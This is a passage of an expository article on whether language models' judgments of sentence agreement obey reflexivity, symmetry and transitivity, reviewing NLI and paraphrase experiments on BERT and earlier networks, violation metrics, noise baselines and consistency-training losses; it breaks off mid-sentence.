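# Symmetry, reflexivity and transitivity in language models' judgments of whether two statements agree

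## Equivalence relations and how a model's judgments are tested against them

When people ask a language model whether two statements agree, they usually mean either that the statements have the same truth value (both true or both false) or that they have the same meaning. The model's yes-or-no answer is an agreement judgment. Besides being individually right or wrong, judgments can contradict each other, and a tester can detect this without knowing any facts about the statements' subject. For example, if a model answers yes for A and B, yes for B and C, and no for A and C, at least one of the three answers is wrong.

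Such a test measures logical consistency, the absence of contradictions among a model's answers. It does not measure accuracy: a set of answers can be consistent and false. The standard comes from elementary mathematics. A relation between items, written ~, is an equivalence relation if it satisfies three axioms:

- Reflexivity: A ~ A. Every statement agrees with itself.
- Symmetry: if A ~ B, then B ~ A. The order of the two statements does not matter.
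- Transitivity: if A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C. Agreement carries over.

"Has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation between people. "Is roughly as tall as" is reflexive and symmetric, but it is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive. Small differences add up, so in a long row of people, each roughly as tall as the next, the last may be a head taller than the first.

An equivalence relation sorts its items into separate groups. The group for any statement A consists of everything that agrees with A, including A itself by reflexivity. Any two members B and C agree with each other, because symmetry gives B ~ A, and transitivity combines this with A ~ C to give B ~ C. No member B agrees with a statement D outside the group, because A ~ B and B ~ D would give A ~ D, which would put D in the group. Repeating this with the remaining statements sorts them all into groups.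 Conversely, for any sorting into separate groups, "is in the same group as" satisfies all three axioms. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, relies on this two-way link to measure how much a collection of texts varies in meaning, since counting the meanings requires groups that do not overlap.

### Truth value, meaning and entailment

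Having the same meaning is a stricter relation than having the same truth value. "Paris is in France" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true but have quite different meanings. Liu gives "Water is vital to human survival" and "Humans must have water to survive" as an example of sentences that have the same meaning but share few words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty from the meanings of its answers, distinguishes sameness of meaning from lexical and syntactic equivalence, which are more superficial. Lexically equivalent sentences use exactly the same symbols. Syntactically equivalent sentences have the same grammatical form but can differ in meaning, as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" do.

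Entailment is a third relation. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains "must" using possible worlds. If the meanings of the words are held fixed, "Tom is not overweight" is true in every possible world where "Tom is thin" is true. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which presents a dataset of Burmese sentence pairs, gives the example that "I like soccer" entails "I like sports", but "I like sports" does not entail "I like soccer". Entailment is therefore reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, and a tester who expected symmetry would mark correct answers as errors.

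Implication is transitive. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats an example in which the question-answering model Macaw violated this property by answering yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?"

Researchers commonly use mutual entailment as their working definition of "same meaning": two statements mean the same thing if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. This definition is too coarse for mathematics, where every theorem is true in every possible world, so any two theorems would count as synonyms. Two statements have the same truth value if both are true or both are false in the actual world. Statements with the same meaning therefore always have the same truth value, but the reverse is seldom true.

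The wording of the question determines which relation a test examines, and it can easily be ambiguous. Liu states the relation as "A is true if and only if B is true" and proves that it is an equivalence relation. If the phrase describes only the actual world, the statements about Paris and the sum belong in the same group, but Liu means logical equivalence, which separates them. Either reading satisfies the axioms, but a mixture of the two may not. A model that judges one pair by truth value and the next by meaning can break transitivity even if each answer is correct on the reading it uses.

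Many tests, especially the older ones, use natural language inference (NLI) instead of asking either question directly. NLI is the task of labelling an ordered pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Reversing a pair can correctly change its label. For example, "I like soccer" followed by "I like sports" is entailment, but the reverse order is neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists several kinds of pairs that are labelled neutral, including sentences on unrelated themes, inferences that fail for reasons of usage and context, and hypotheses more specific than their premise. It also reports that human annotators agree less on neutral pairs than on the other two labels.

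Contradiction, by contrast, has to be symmetric. If two statements cannot both be true, their order is irrelevant. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, built a test on this, and added four rules that link the labels of three sentences P, H and Z:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
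- If P is neutral to H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral to H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

Their example of the second rule uses three statements: John is on a train to Berlin (P), John is travelling to Berlin (H), and John is having lunch in Berlin (Z). P entails H, and H rules out Z, so P rules out Z.

People break the symmetry rule too. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites earlier work by Kalouli and colleagues, who found that annotators of the SICK corpus had marked some pairs as contradictory in only one direction without noticing. When *Math Natural Language Inference* gave language models contradictory mathematical sentences in both orders, their judgments were asymmetric for 49 of a stated 495 pairs. (The paper gives the count as 5 times 93, which is 465.) That is about one in ten, which the paper rates as better than the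 human annotators. Human labels are an awkward standard for logic, because the axioms hold whether or not people's judgments follow them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* uses the phrase "entailment by democracy" for defining entailment by what people commonly infer, a practice that is reasonable for studying everyday usage but cannot establish that an inference is correct.

### What a violation rules out

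Suppose each statement A has one fixed truth value, v(A). Then "A has the same truth value as B" means v(A) = v(B). This relation is reflexive because v(A) = v(A), symmetric because v(A) = v(B) implies v(B) = v(A), and transitive because v(A) = v(B) and v(B) = v(C) together imply v(A) = v(C).

The useful part is the contrapositive. Any answers that come from an assignment of truth values, however absurd the assignment, satisfy the axioms. So if a model's answers break an axiom, no assignment of truth values reproduces them. For ten statements there are 1,024 possible assignments, and one violation excludes them all. (Whether a model has beliefs that such an assignment could describe is a separate question.)

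The proof assumes that each statement has a fixed truth value, but "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" has none until it is clear which boat and which occasion are meant. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced the widely used SNLI corpus, noted that whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. The Pacific sentence contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both are about the same boat, and the pair is neutral if they are not. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) discusses this pair and reports that, after some piloting of the instructions, its annotators agreed with each other about as well as SNLI's had. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) calls the assumption that premise and hypothesis are about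 the same things "reference determinacy". If "the boat" means one boat when A is compared with B and another when B is compared with C, answers that appear to violate transitivity are not inconsistent. Good test statements therefore name their subject, date and conditions.

Sameness of truth value obeys a further rule that is not among the axioms. There are only two truth values, so at least two of any three statements must agree. Answering "no" for all three pairs breaks this rule but not the axioms, since each statement can form a group of one. Three "no" answers are acceptable for sameness of meaning.

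With this rule added, checking triples is enough. The result comes from the theory of signed graphs, which are networks whose links each carry a plus or a minus. *Positive and Negative Relationships* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010), a textbook chapter on friends and enemies in social networks, proves a theorem that Frank Harary published in 1953. If every pair in a network has a link, and every triangle has either three pluses or exactly one, then either all links are pluses or the network splits into two camps, with pluses inside each camp and minuses between them. Here the points are statements, a plus is a "yes" and a minus is a "no". The proof takes any statement A and puts A and everything that agrees with it in camp X, and the rest in camp Y. Two members of X must agree, or they would form a triangle with A that has exactly one "no". Two members of Y must agree, or they would form a triangle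 with A that has three. A member of X and a member of Y must disagree, or their triangle with A would have exactly one "no". Calling the statements in X true and those in Y false gives the assignment of truth values.

Easley and Kleinberg also prove a weaker version, which goes back to James Davis and permits triangles of three minuses. The points can then fall into any number of groups, which is the right standard for sameness of meaning. Three statements make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of yes-or-no answers. Three of these patterns have exactly one "no" and break transitivity, while the all-"no" pattern breaks only the two-value rule. Coin-flip answers would fail the meaning test on 37.5% of triples and the truth-value test on 50%.

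Testers often cannot ask about every pair, since fifty statements already make 1,225 of them. Instead of triangles, they can then check cycles, which are chains of questions that return to the starting statement. Easley and Kleinberg show that truth values can reproduce the answers if and only if no cycle has an odd number of "no" answers. If the statements can form any number of groups, the only forbidden cycles are those with exactly one "no". *Weakly Negative Circles Versus Best Clustering in Signed Graphs* (Gottstein, Parsaei-Majd and Zaslavsky, 2024) starts from this result, which is due to Davis. For example, suppose the questions link five statements in a ring, from A to E and back to A, and the answers are yes, no, yes, no, no. No truth values fit, because the cycle has three "no" answers. The same answers are consistent as judgments of meaning, with A and B in one group, C and D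 in another, and E alone.

Pair answers don't determine which statements the model treats as true, because swapping every "true" and "false" in an assignment leaves the pair answers unchanged. A tester can close this gap by also asking the model separately whether each statement is true. The pair answer for A and B should be yes exactly when the two separate verdicts match. This check catches pair answers that satisfy every axiom but conflict with the model's verdicts on the individual statements. It is equivalent to applying the three-statement rule with a known truth, such as "2 + 2 = 4", as the third statement, because calling A true amounts to saying that A agrees with that known truth. If the pair question is about meaning instead of truth value, different verdicts still require a no, but matching verdicts don't require a yes, because statements with different meanings can both be true.

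### A worked example

Three statements say that water at sea-level pressure boils at 100 degrees Celsius, 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 373.15 kelvin, respectively. All three are true and give the same temperature. The tester asks whether the statements in every ordered pair agree, including each statement with itself, and should get nine "yes" answers. The invented answers below show every kind of violation at once. R marks an answer that violates reflexivity, S an answer that is part of a symmetry violation, T an answer that is part of a transitivity violation, and N one of three mutual "no" answers.

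| Shown first | Celsius second | Fahrenheit second | Kelvin second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | yes | yes (S, T) | no (T) |
| Fahrenheit | no (S, N) | yes | yes (S, T) |
| Kelvin | no (N) | no (S, N) | no (R) |

The diagonal tests reflexivity, which fails because the model judges that the kelvin statement does not agree with itself. Mirror-image cells test symmetry. The model judges that Celsius and Fahrenheit agree in one order but not in the other, and it does the same with Fahrenheit and kelvin. This is an order effect, a change in the answer caused only by which statement comes first. The answer for Celsius and kelvin is "no" in both orders, which is wrong but symmetric. The three cells above the diagonal break transitivity because Celsius agrees with Fahrenheit and Fahrenheit with kelvin, but Celsius does not agree with kelvin. The three cells below the diagonal are all "no", which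 breaks the two-value rule. A tester who asked about each pair in only one order would have found either the transitivity failure or the two-value failure, depending on the order, and would have missed the asymmetry.

Suppose the model also calls each statement true when asked about it separately. The cross-check then requires "yes" in all nine cells, but five of them do not have that answer.

The nine answers could be consistent without all being correct. Suppose the model judged that the Celsius and Fahrenheit statements agree with each other but not with the kelvin statement. If it also judged that each statement agrees with itself, and gave the same answer for each pair in both orders, its answers would pass the tests of reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity. They would fit the view that water boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit but not at 373.15 kelvin, which is wrong about temperature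 scales but involves no contradiction among the answers.

### Two ways to count violations

Li and colleagues define two measures, global and conditional violation. Global violation is the share of all tested items, pairs or triples on which the model's answers break a rule. Conditional violation divides the same number of violations by only the cases where the "if" part of the rule holds in the model's own answers.

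In the boiling-water table, two of the three pairs break symmetry, a violation rate of 67%. Only those two pairs have a "yes" in either order, so the conditional rate is 100%. The two rates differ more for transitivity. Three statements can be put into the rule in six orders, and one of the six breaks it, a violation rate of 17%. The "if" part of the rule doesn't hold in the other five, so the conditional rate is again 100%.

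The plain rate can be misleadingly low. A model that answers "no" to everything has a 0% violation rate on symmetry and transitivity, because neither rule ever applies; only reflexivity and the two-value rule expose the problem. Adding unrelated sentences to a test also lowers the plain rate. It doesn't lower the conditional rate, but that rate may be based on only a few cases (one, in the table above). And since each model's own "yes" answers determine the denominator, two models' conditional rates may be based on quite different items.

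The measures gave very different results for one classifier that Li and colleagues built on the language model BERT: 18.1% against 59.6% for the symmetry of contradiction, and 4.5% against 14.8% for transitivity. Li and colleagues describe the 59.6% as the chance that, after a contradiction verdict in one order, the other order disagrees, but their formula divides by the pairs with a contradiction verdict in at least one order. Of 1,000 such pairs, 596 would have one contradiction verdict and 404 would have two. That makes 1,404 verdicts, of which 596 lack a match in the other order, so the chance they describe is 42%.

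How transitive a model appears depends as much on the unit counted as on the denominator. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested whether language models judge other texts transitively. Violation rates averaged between 0.8% and 4.1%, depending on the judge and the criterion, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one violation.

Triples also overlap, so one wrong answer can break several of them. If ten statements all agree and the model gets one pair wrong, that one answer out of 45 breaks eight of the 120 triples. Gottstein and colleagues give a more extreme case with four statements, where the answers are "no" for two pairs that have no statement in common and "yes" for the other four pairs. All four triples break, but changing two answers makes them all consistent. The smallest number of answers that must change is arguably the fairest measure of inconsistency, but finding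 it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large sets in general.

### How much chance alone produces

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing what rate random errors alone would produce. Assume that each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Reflexivity then fails for a given statement with probability e. Symmetry fails when the answers for the two orders of a pair differ, which happens when exactly one is wrong and has probability 2e(1 − e). For three equivalent statements, with each pair asked about once, all three answers should be "yes". Transitivity fails when exactly one is "no", which has probability 3e(1 − e)². The conditional rate counts only the cases where the model answers "yes" to both A ~ B and B ~ C, and measures how often it then answers "no" to A ~ C. Those cases occur with probability (1 − e)², and the conditional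 rate is e because the third answer is independent of the first two.

| Rule | Expected rate | e = 1% | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | e | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Symmetry | 2e(1 − e) | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% | 32% |
| Transitivity | 3e(1 − e)² | 2.9% | 13.5% | 24.3% | 38.4% |
| Transitivity, conditional | e | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, breaks transitivity on 13.5% of triples. The rate is this high because each triple involves three judgments, any of which could be wrong, and not because the model is especially weak at chaining judgments together.

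The transitivity figures hold only for statements that really are equivalent. If three statements all differ in meaning and e is still 5%, transitivity fails only when two answers are wrongly "yes" and the third is correctly "no", which happens on 0.7% of triples. The conditional rate, however, rises to 95%, because the "if" part holds only when two answers are wrong, and the third answer, usually a correct "no", then counts as a violation. The same error rate can therefore give a conditional rate of 5% or 95%, depending on the test material. The full truth-value test, which also forbids three "no" answers, avoids this problem. It fails whenever an odd number of the three answers is wrong, which has probability 3e(1 − e)² + e³ for any three statements, or 13.6% at e = 5%.

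Using a single e is a simplification. Liu treats a model's answer about a pair as a random draw, with one probability of "yes" for equivalent pairs and another for non-equivalent pairs. A model that tends to answer "yes" makes few errors on equivalent pairs and many on non-equivalent ones, so its baseline changes with the proportion of equivalent pairs.

Comparing violations with a noise baseline has a precedent in psychology. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains some classic errors in human probability judgment as sound reasoning plus random variation. One is the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Participants whose estimates varied more at random committed it more often (a correlation of 0.57). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a similar baseline to show that noise does not fully explain intransitivity in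 models' preferences. Its null model gives each option a hidden score plus random noise, so any apparent cycle comes from the noise. The measured intransitivity exceeded what this null model predicts for every combination of language model and dataset.

For symmetry, this comparison has little power to distinguish errors that always occur in the same order from random ones. If a model's answer changes when the two statements are swapped, exactly one of its two answers is wrong, so a model with an average error rate of 5% can violate symmetry on at most 10% of pairs. Random errors would already produce a violation rate of 9.5%. A rate well below that is more informative, because it means the model tends to get both orders wrong together, as it would if it were consistently mistaken about the facts.

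Repeated sampling separates random slips from recurring errors. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Liu cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which six models gave differing outputs from run to run even at temperature 0, where the choice should be deterministic. If a model's slips are independent from run to run, a majority vote removes most of them, but it does not remove an error that recurs in every run. For independent slips with e at 5%, the majority of three runs is wrong 0.7% of the time and the majority of five runs 0.1%. Expected symmetry violations fall from 9.5% with a single run to 1.4% with three and 0.2% with five.

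Voting pair by pair can also create a violation that no single run contained. Suppose that in one run only A and B agree, in another only B and C agree, and in a third all three agree. Each run is consistent, but the majority verdicts are that A agrees with B, B agrees with C, and A does not agree with C, which violates transitivity. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), an introduction to combining the verdicts of several judges, treats questions of the form "Is x = y?" as a separate problem in this field, with the axioms as constraints on the answers. It is safest to report the violations within each run alongside those in the majority verdicts.

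Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces mismatches caused by noise, but it makes mismatches caused by a fixed order effect more likely. Say a model answers yes 80% of the time when the Celsius statement comes first and 30% of the time when the Fahrenheit statement does. One run in each order gives a mismatch with probability 62%. With many runs, the majority answer is yes in one order and no in the other, so a mismatch is almost certain. Pooling the two orders would give an average of 55% yes and hide the effect. To measure it, a tester has to repeat the question in each order and compare the two shares of yes answers.

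## 2018 to 2022: classifiers of sentence pairs

The first models that researchers tested against these axioms were classifiers, networks trained on thousands of labelled sentence pairs. These models take two sentences and return a probability for each of a few fixed labels, but cannot answer a question put in words. The label with the highest probability counts as the model's judgment, so the relation it judges depends on the labels in its training data. Most of the early tests used the three NLI labels, and the main question was whether the model would find the same contradictions when the two sentences were swapped.

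### Contradictions in reverse

Minervini and Riedel seem to have run the first such test in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018). They wrote down five rules for NLI labels. Entailment is reflexive and transitive, and contradiction is symmetric. Under the other two rules, a sentence does not contradict one that entails it or one that is neutral to it. On SNLI's 549,367 training pairs, they counted how often three pre-BERT networks broke each rule except transitivity.

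| Network | Accuracy on SNLI test pairs | Sentences that do not entail themselves | Contradictions not repeated in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% | 23.76% | 46.17% |
| DAM | 86.29% | 0.09% | 16.70% |
| ESIM | 87.25% | 1.00% | 9.84% |

The networks differ by about six points in accuracy but by a factor of nearly five in symmetry. DAM is slightly less accurate than ESIM and breaks reflexivity far less often, yet it is worse on symmetry, so a good result on one axiom does not predict a good result on another. The last column gives the share of contradictions found in the original order that the network missed in the reverse order. The networks had trained on these pairs, but only in the original order.

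*What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) swapped premise and hypothesis in NLI test data and compared the accuracy of six models before and after. On contradiction pairs, where the correct label stays the same, ESIM fell from 86.1% to 70.1% and InferSent from 85.9% to 68.2%. KIM, which extends ESIM with a database of synonyms, antonyms and similar word relations, fell least, from 84.5% to 79.6%. These falls understate the number of changed labels, because pairs that go from wrong to right offset pairs that go from right to wrong, so ESIM must have changed its label on at least 16% of the contradiction pairs.

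Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how people wrote the training data. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses for it. They often used words such as "nobody" or "nothing" to write a contradiction, and replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", to write an entailment. A network can learn to classify pairs by these words in the second sentence without comparing the two sentences. Swapping the sentences moves the words into the first one, where the network has not learned to use them.

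The errors could also come from faulty swapped pairs. Some neutral pairs do become entailment when reversed, as Wang and colleagues concede. To check whether the data caused the errors, they listed the 400 swapped pairs that each of five models misclassified most often. No two lists shared more than seven pairs. Faulty pairs should have caused errors in several models, so most of these errors probably come from the individual models.

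### BERT and the caption triples

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is trained on a large body of ordinary text before any labelled pairs, and it soon became more accurate than the older networks. Li and colleagues tested whether it was also more consistent. They trained it on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar corpus with more varied kinds of text, and compared it with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. Checking consistency doesn't require correct labels, so they could use any sentences. They chose 100,000 triples of image captions from MS COCO, sampling at random among captions on the same topic. They used each triple to test the four transitivity rules, and its first pair, in both orders, to test the symmetry of contradiction.

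The rules that start from a neutral pair are less obvious than the other two, but both have short proofs. Suppose P is neutral to H, H entails Z, and P contradicts Z. Then whenever P is true, Z is false, and H must also be false because H entails Z. This means P contradicts H, which is impossible if P is neutral to H. So P cannot contradict Z. The fourth rule follows in the same way.

BERT trained on all the data had the conditional violation rates given earlier, 59.6% for symmetry and 14.8% for transitivity. The LSTM's rates were 53.6% and 16.0%, so BERT was more accurate but not clearly more consistent. When Li and colleagues trained BERT on 1% of the labels, its rates were 71.7% for symmetry and 13.4% for transitivity, so more labelled data helped only with symmetry.

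In one training run, BERT labelled 10,712 of the 100,000 caption pairs as contradictions in both orders and 16,091 in only one order. It labelled about four-fifths of these symmetry failures as neutral in the other order and the remaining 2,999 as entailment, which is a worse mistake. If P entails H, both are true whenever P is, so they cannot contradict each other unless P is impossible.

These rates are much higher than the 9.84% that Minervini and Riedel found for ESIM, an older and less accurate network. Part of the gap comes from how the rates are counted, but even the 42% calculated earlier, which counts verdict by verdict as they do, is far higher. The test sentences probably explain much of the rest. People wrote each SNLI hypothesis about the scene in its premise, while two captions drawn at random usually describe different photographs. As with the two sinking boats, nothing in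 the input determines whether to read the captions as describing the same scene. If a model gives similar probabilities to contradiction and neutral for such a pair, reversing the order may be enough to change its verdict.

The overall figure of 14.8% for transitivity combines four rules that differ greatly in difficulty. The table gives BERT's results for each rule in the same training run. The second column is the plain violation rate divided by the conditional one. The last column shows how often BERT would have broken each rule if its label for P and Z were unrelated to its other two labels.

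| Rule | Share of triples where the "if" part holds | Conditional violation rate | Rate for an unrelated third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P entails H and H entails Z, so P entails Z | about 4% | 16.0% | 79% |
| P entails H and H contradicts Z, so P contradicts Z | about 4% | 49.6% | 81% |
| P is neutral to H and H entails Z, so P does not contradict Z | about 13% | 9.0% | 19% |
| P is neutral to H and H contradicts Z, so P does not entail Z | about 11% | 9.3% | 21% |

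The two neutral rules supply about three-quarters of the cases and are easier to satisfy, because each forbids only one of the three labels. BERT broke all four rules much less often than unrelated labels would, but it still broke the second in about half of the cases where it applied. Li and colleagues open their paper with a violation rate of about 46% for this rule, from a BERT model with an F-score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 90% on SNLI. The 49.6% in the table comes from their detailed results.

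A violation of transitivity does not show which of the three judgments is wrong. Minervini and Riedel found a case in which DAM judged that a sentence about a boy drinking from a fountain entails "A male is getting a drink of water", and that this entails the first sentence with "man" in place of "boy". DAM correctly did not judge that the sentence about the boy entails the one about the man. Its second judgment was wrong, since a male who is drinking water may be a boy.

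In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) avoided disputes about scenes and labels by inventing a small language. Its sentences combine ordinary words such as "all", "some" and "don't" with nouns and verbs that are new to the network, as in "All blickets wug". The grammar and a fixed hierarchy of word meanings determine which of seven relations holds between two sentences. Reversing a pair swaps entailment and reverse entailment but leaves the other five relations unchanged. For their consistency probe, they took every pair with new words that a network had labelled correctly and checked whether the network also labelled the reversed pair correctly.

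Four networks scored between 93% and 96% on new combinations of familiar words, and for most relations they passed this probe at least 87% of the time. The exception was negation, which holds when exactly one of the two sentences must be true, as with "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug". The networks labelled only 57% to 67% of the reversed negation pairs correctly, and nine times as much training data raised this to between 66% and 84%. The scores also varied widely between sets of invented words. All four networks scored 100% on equivalence, though pairs of identical sentences are guaranteed to pass because reversing them changes nothing.

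### Are these two sentences paraphrases?

NLI tests the axioms indirectly, since entailment is not symmetric and contradiction is not agreement. Paraphrase identification, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, directly judges agreement. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) tested BERT on this task for symmetry and reflexivity. They used pairs of Quora questions labelled as duplicates or not, and sentence pairs from news articles (MRPC) and Twitter. They also used PAWS, a set of adversarial pairs made by swapping words within a sentence, so that two sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning.

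| Training and test data | Accuracy | Labels changed on reversal | Changes expected from independent errors | Identical pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 90.10% | 3.70% | 18% | 2.40% |
| Trained on Quora, tested on PAWS | 32.94% | 2.66% | 44% | 7.36% |
| Quora and PAWS together | 90.69% | 4.0% | 17% | 0.54% |
| MRPC | 83.65% | 8.46% | 27% | 0% |
| Twitter | 89.98% | 7.08% | 18% | 0% |

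The fourth column applies the noise formula 2e(1 − e), where e is BERT's error rate. In every row, BERT changed far fewer labels than it would have if its errors in the two orders were independent, so most of its mistakes were the same in both orders. The most extreme case is PAWS, where a model trained only on Quora mislabelled two-thirds of the pairs but changed its label on fewer than 3% of them when they were reversed. It was more symmetric on these pairs than on the ordinary Quora questions.

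RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with a revised training procedure, changed about 4.7% of its labels on the Quora pairs but rejected fewer than 1% of pairs of identical sentences.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' scores, not just their yes-or-no labels. On the Quora data, 30.51% of paraphrase pairs scored higher than their first sentence paired with itself. This does not violate reflexivity, because both scores can be high enough for a "yes". But a search that uses the scores to find the closest match to a question may not rank the question itself first. On PAWS, the model trained on Quora scored 43.21% of the non-paraphrase pairs higher than the first sentence paired with itself.

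They attribute the asymmetry to the way BERT reads the two sentences, as one sequence with a separator between them. Exchanging the sentences produces a different sequence, and the network's internal representation of it can differ all the way to the final layer. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, attribute part of the problem to positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each word's position in the sequence. Removing these embeddings isn't a good solution, because models without them performed poorly in earlier work that Kumar and Joshi cite.

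Goodwin and colleagues tested networks that encode each sentence separately and then combine the results, partly by subtracting one from the other. These networks still gave different answers when the sentences were swapped, so reading the sentences together cannot be the whole cause. The training data can contribute too. Chen and colleagues found that some sentences appear almost a hundred times as the first member of a Twitter pair, which they consider part of the reason labels change so often on that dataset.

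For comparison, they built a simple model that counts the words and two-word sequences in each sentence and answers "yes" if the cosine similarity between the two sets of counts is above 0.5. This model could not break symmetry or reflexivity, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, and every sentence is perfectly similar to itself. But its accuracy on the Quora questions was only 64.75%.

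Chen and colleagues did not test transitivity, and their simple model would fail it on the sentences "Cats chase mice", "Dogs chase mice" and "Dogs chase birds". The model's counting method gives a similarity of 0.6 for the first and second sentences, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0.2 for the first and third. It would therefore output "yes" for the first two pairs and "no" for the last. Any rule that outputs "yes" above some threshold of similarity can fail transitivity in this way, as can the relation "is roughly as tall as".

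Whether a "no" for two identical sentences is an error depends on what "paraphrase" means. Chen and colleagues point out that one published definition requires different wording, which excludes identical sentences. They argue that a test of whether a model understands meaning should not make an exception for identical sentences, which is reasonable if the model's task is to judge sameness of meaning. Whether judgments should be symmetric also depends on their purpose. Someone searching a database of questions may want those that contain the query, and a question can contain the query without the query containing the question.

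### Training models to be consistent

The most direct fix is to add the missing cases to the training data. When Chen and colleagues included every Quora pair in both orders, BERT changed about half as many labels as before when pairs were reversed. Adding identical pairs worked even better, as BERT then accepted every identical pair. Reflexivity is probably easier to teach this way than symmetry, since a model can satisfy it by learning to recognise exact copies.

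Li and colleagues instead made the rules part of the training objective. A network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a number, the loss, so a rule has to be turned into a number that grows as the network's probabilities depart from it. Let c(P,H) be the probability of contradiction when P comes first, and c(H,P) the probability when H does. The symmetry rule says that a contradiction in either order implies one in the other. For an implication "if A then B", where A has probability a and B has probability b, Li and colleagues use the value min(1, b/a). This is 1 if b is at least as large as a, and less than 1 otherwise. They represent "and" by multiplication, so the whole rule has the value

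min(1, c(H,P)/c(P,H)) × min(1, c(P,H)/c(H,P)).

One of the two factors is always 1. The other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss:

|log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|.

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the rule has the value 1/3 and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they are equal, the loss is zero. The same method gives the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers already use for labelled examples. The value of the rule "the model gives the annotator's label" is the probability of that label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

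The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so 0.009 and 0.003 also give a loss of 1.10, although both are far too low for a verdict of contradiction. This is why random sentences were useful for training. In the first pass through the data, the symmetry loss was above zero for about 98% of random caption pairs.

The transitivity losses follow the same pattern. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that P entails H and 0.8 that H entails Z. There is no penalty if the probability that P entails Z is at least the product of the two, 0.72. If that probability is only 0.36, half the required value, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Only 6.8% of triples had a loss above zero in the first pass, so they gave the network less to learn from than pairs did.

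Training with both kinds of loss reduced BERT's conditional violation rate from 59.6% to 25.5% for symmetry and from 14.8% to 4.2% for transitivity. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 90.1% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 83.5% to 84.2% on MultiNLI. Extra training without the new losses did not reduce the violations. A model trained with the new losses and only 1% of the labels had lower violation rates (34.0% for symmetry and 10.4% for transitivity) than an ordinary model trained with all the labels.

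The gains are less impressive than they look. In the run with published label counts, the number of caption pairs that BERT called neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425, and the number it called contradictory in both orders fell from 10,712 to 4,025. A model that calls everything neutral never breaks symmetry or any of the four transitivity rules, and Li and colleagues note that training on the losses without labelled data can push a network towards this. The repair also barely changed how often the model broke the two harder transitivity rules when they applied. This conditional rate fell from 16.0% to 15.1% for the first rule and from 49.6% to 46.5% for the second. The model broke these two rules less often mainly because it made fewer of the judgments that make them apply. The overall rate fell because the model improved on the two neutral rules, which now also made up a larger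 share of the cases.

More neutral labels might still be an improvement, since two random captions are often unrelated. The stable accuracy does not show whether they are, because SNLI and MultiNLI contain equal numbers of the three labels, whereas pairs of unrelated sentences are far more common in the world. Li and colleagues themselves doubt that about 7,000 neutral test pairs can represent all such pairs.

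Minervini and Riedel's earlier loss uses the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6. Their method edits sentences to find those on which the network is most inconsistent, and then trains on them. This raised DAM's accuracy from 47.40% to 83.33% on a set built from the 100 SNLI pairs with the greatest inconsistency, each in both orders. The starting accuracy was low largely because the pairs were chosen for inconsistency, and a network that breaks one of these rules on a pair must have at least one of the two labels wrong. On the ordinary SNLI test set, accuracy rose by only 0.14 points.

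Wang and colleagues included a network trained with this method in their swapping test. Swapping an entailment pair usually changes the correct label, so a sound model should rarely still answer "entailment". The other five models gave that answer for 8% to 42% of the swapped pairs. The network trained for consistency gave it for 86.0%, slightly more than before the swap. Its accuracy on contradictions still fell by about ten points when the pairs were swapped. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, but the training may have taught the network to ignore sentence order even where it matters.

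Kumar and Joshi later measured a cost of that kind. They showed each paraphrase pair to the network in both orders and added a penalty for any difference between the two sets of probabilities. Their loss is the sum of the ordinary losses for the two orders plus λ × D(p‖q), where p and q are the probabilities in the two orders and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They raised λ from 0 to 100 during training, so that the network first learned the task and only then had to become consistent. For D they tried two standard measures:

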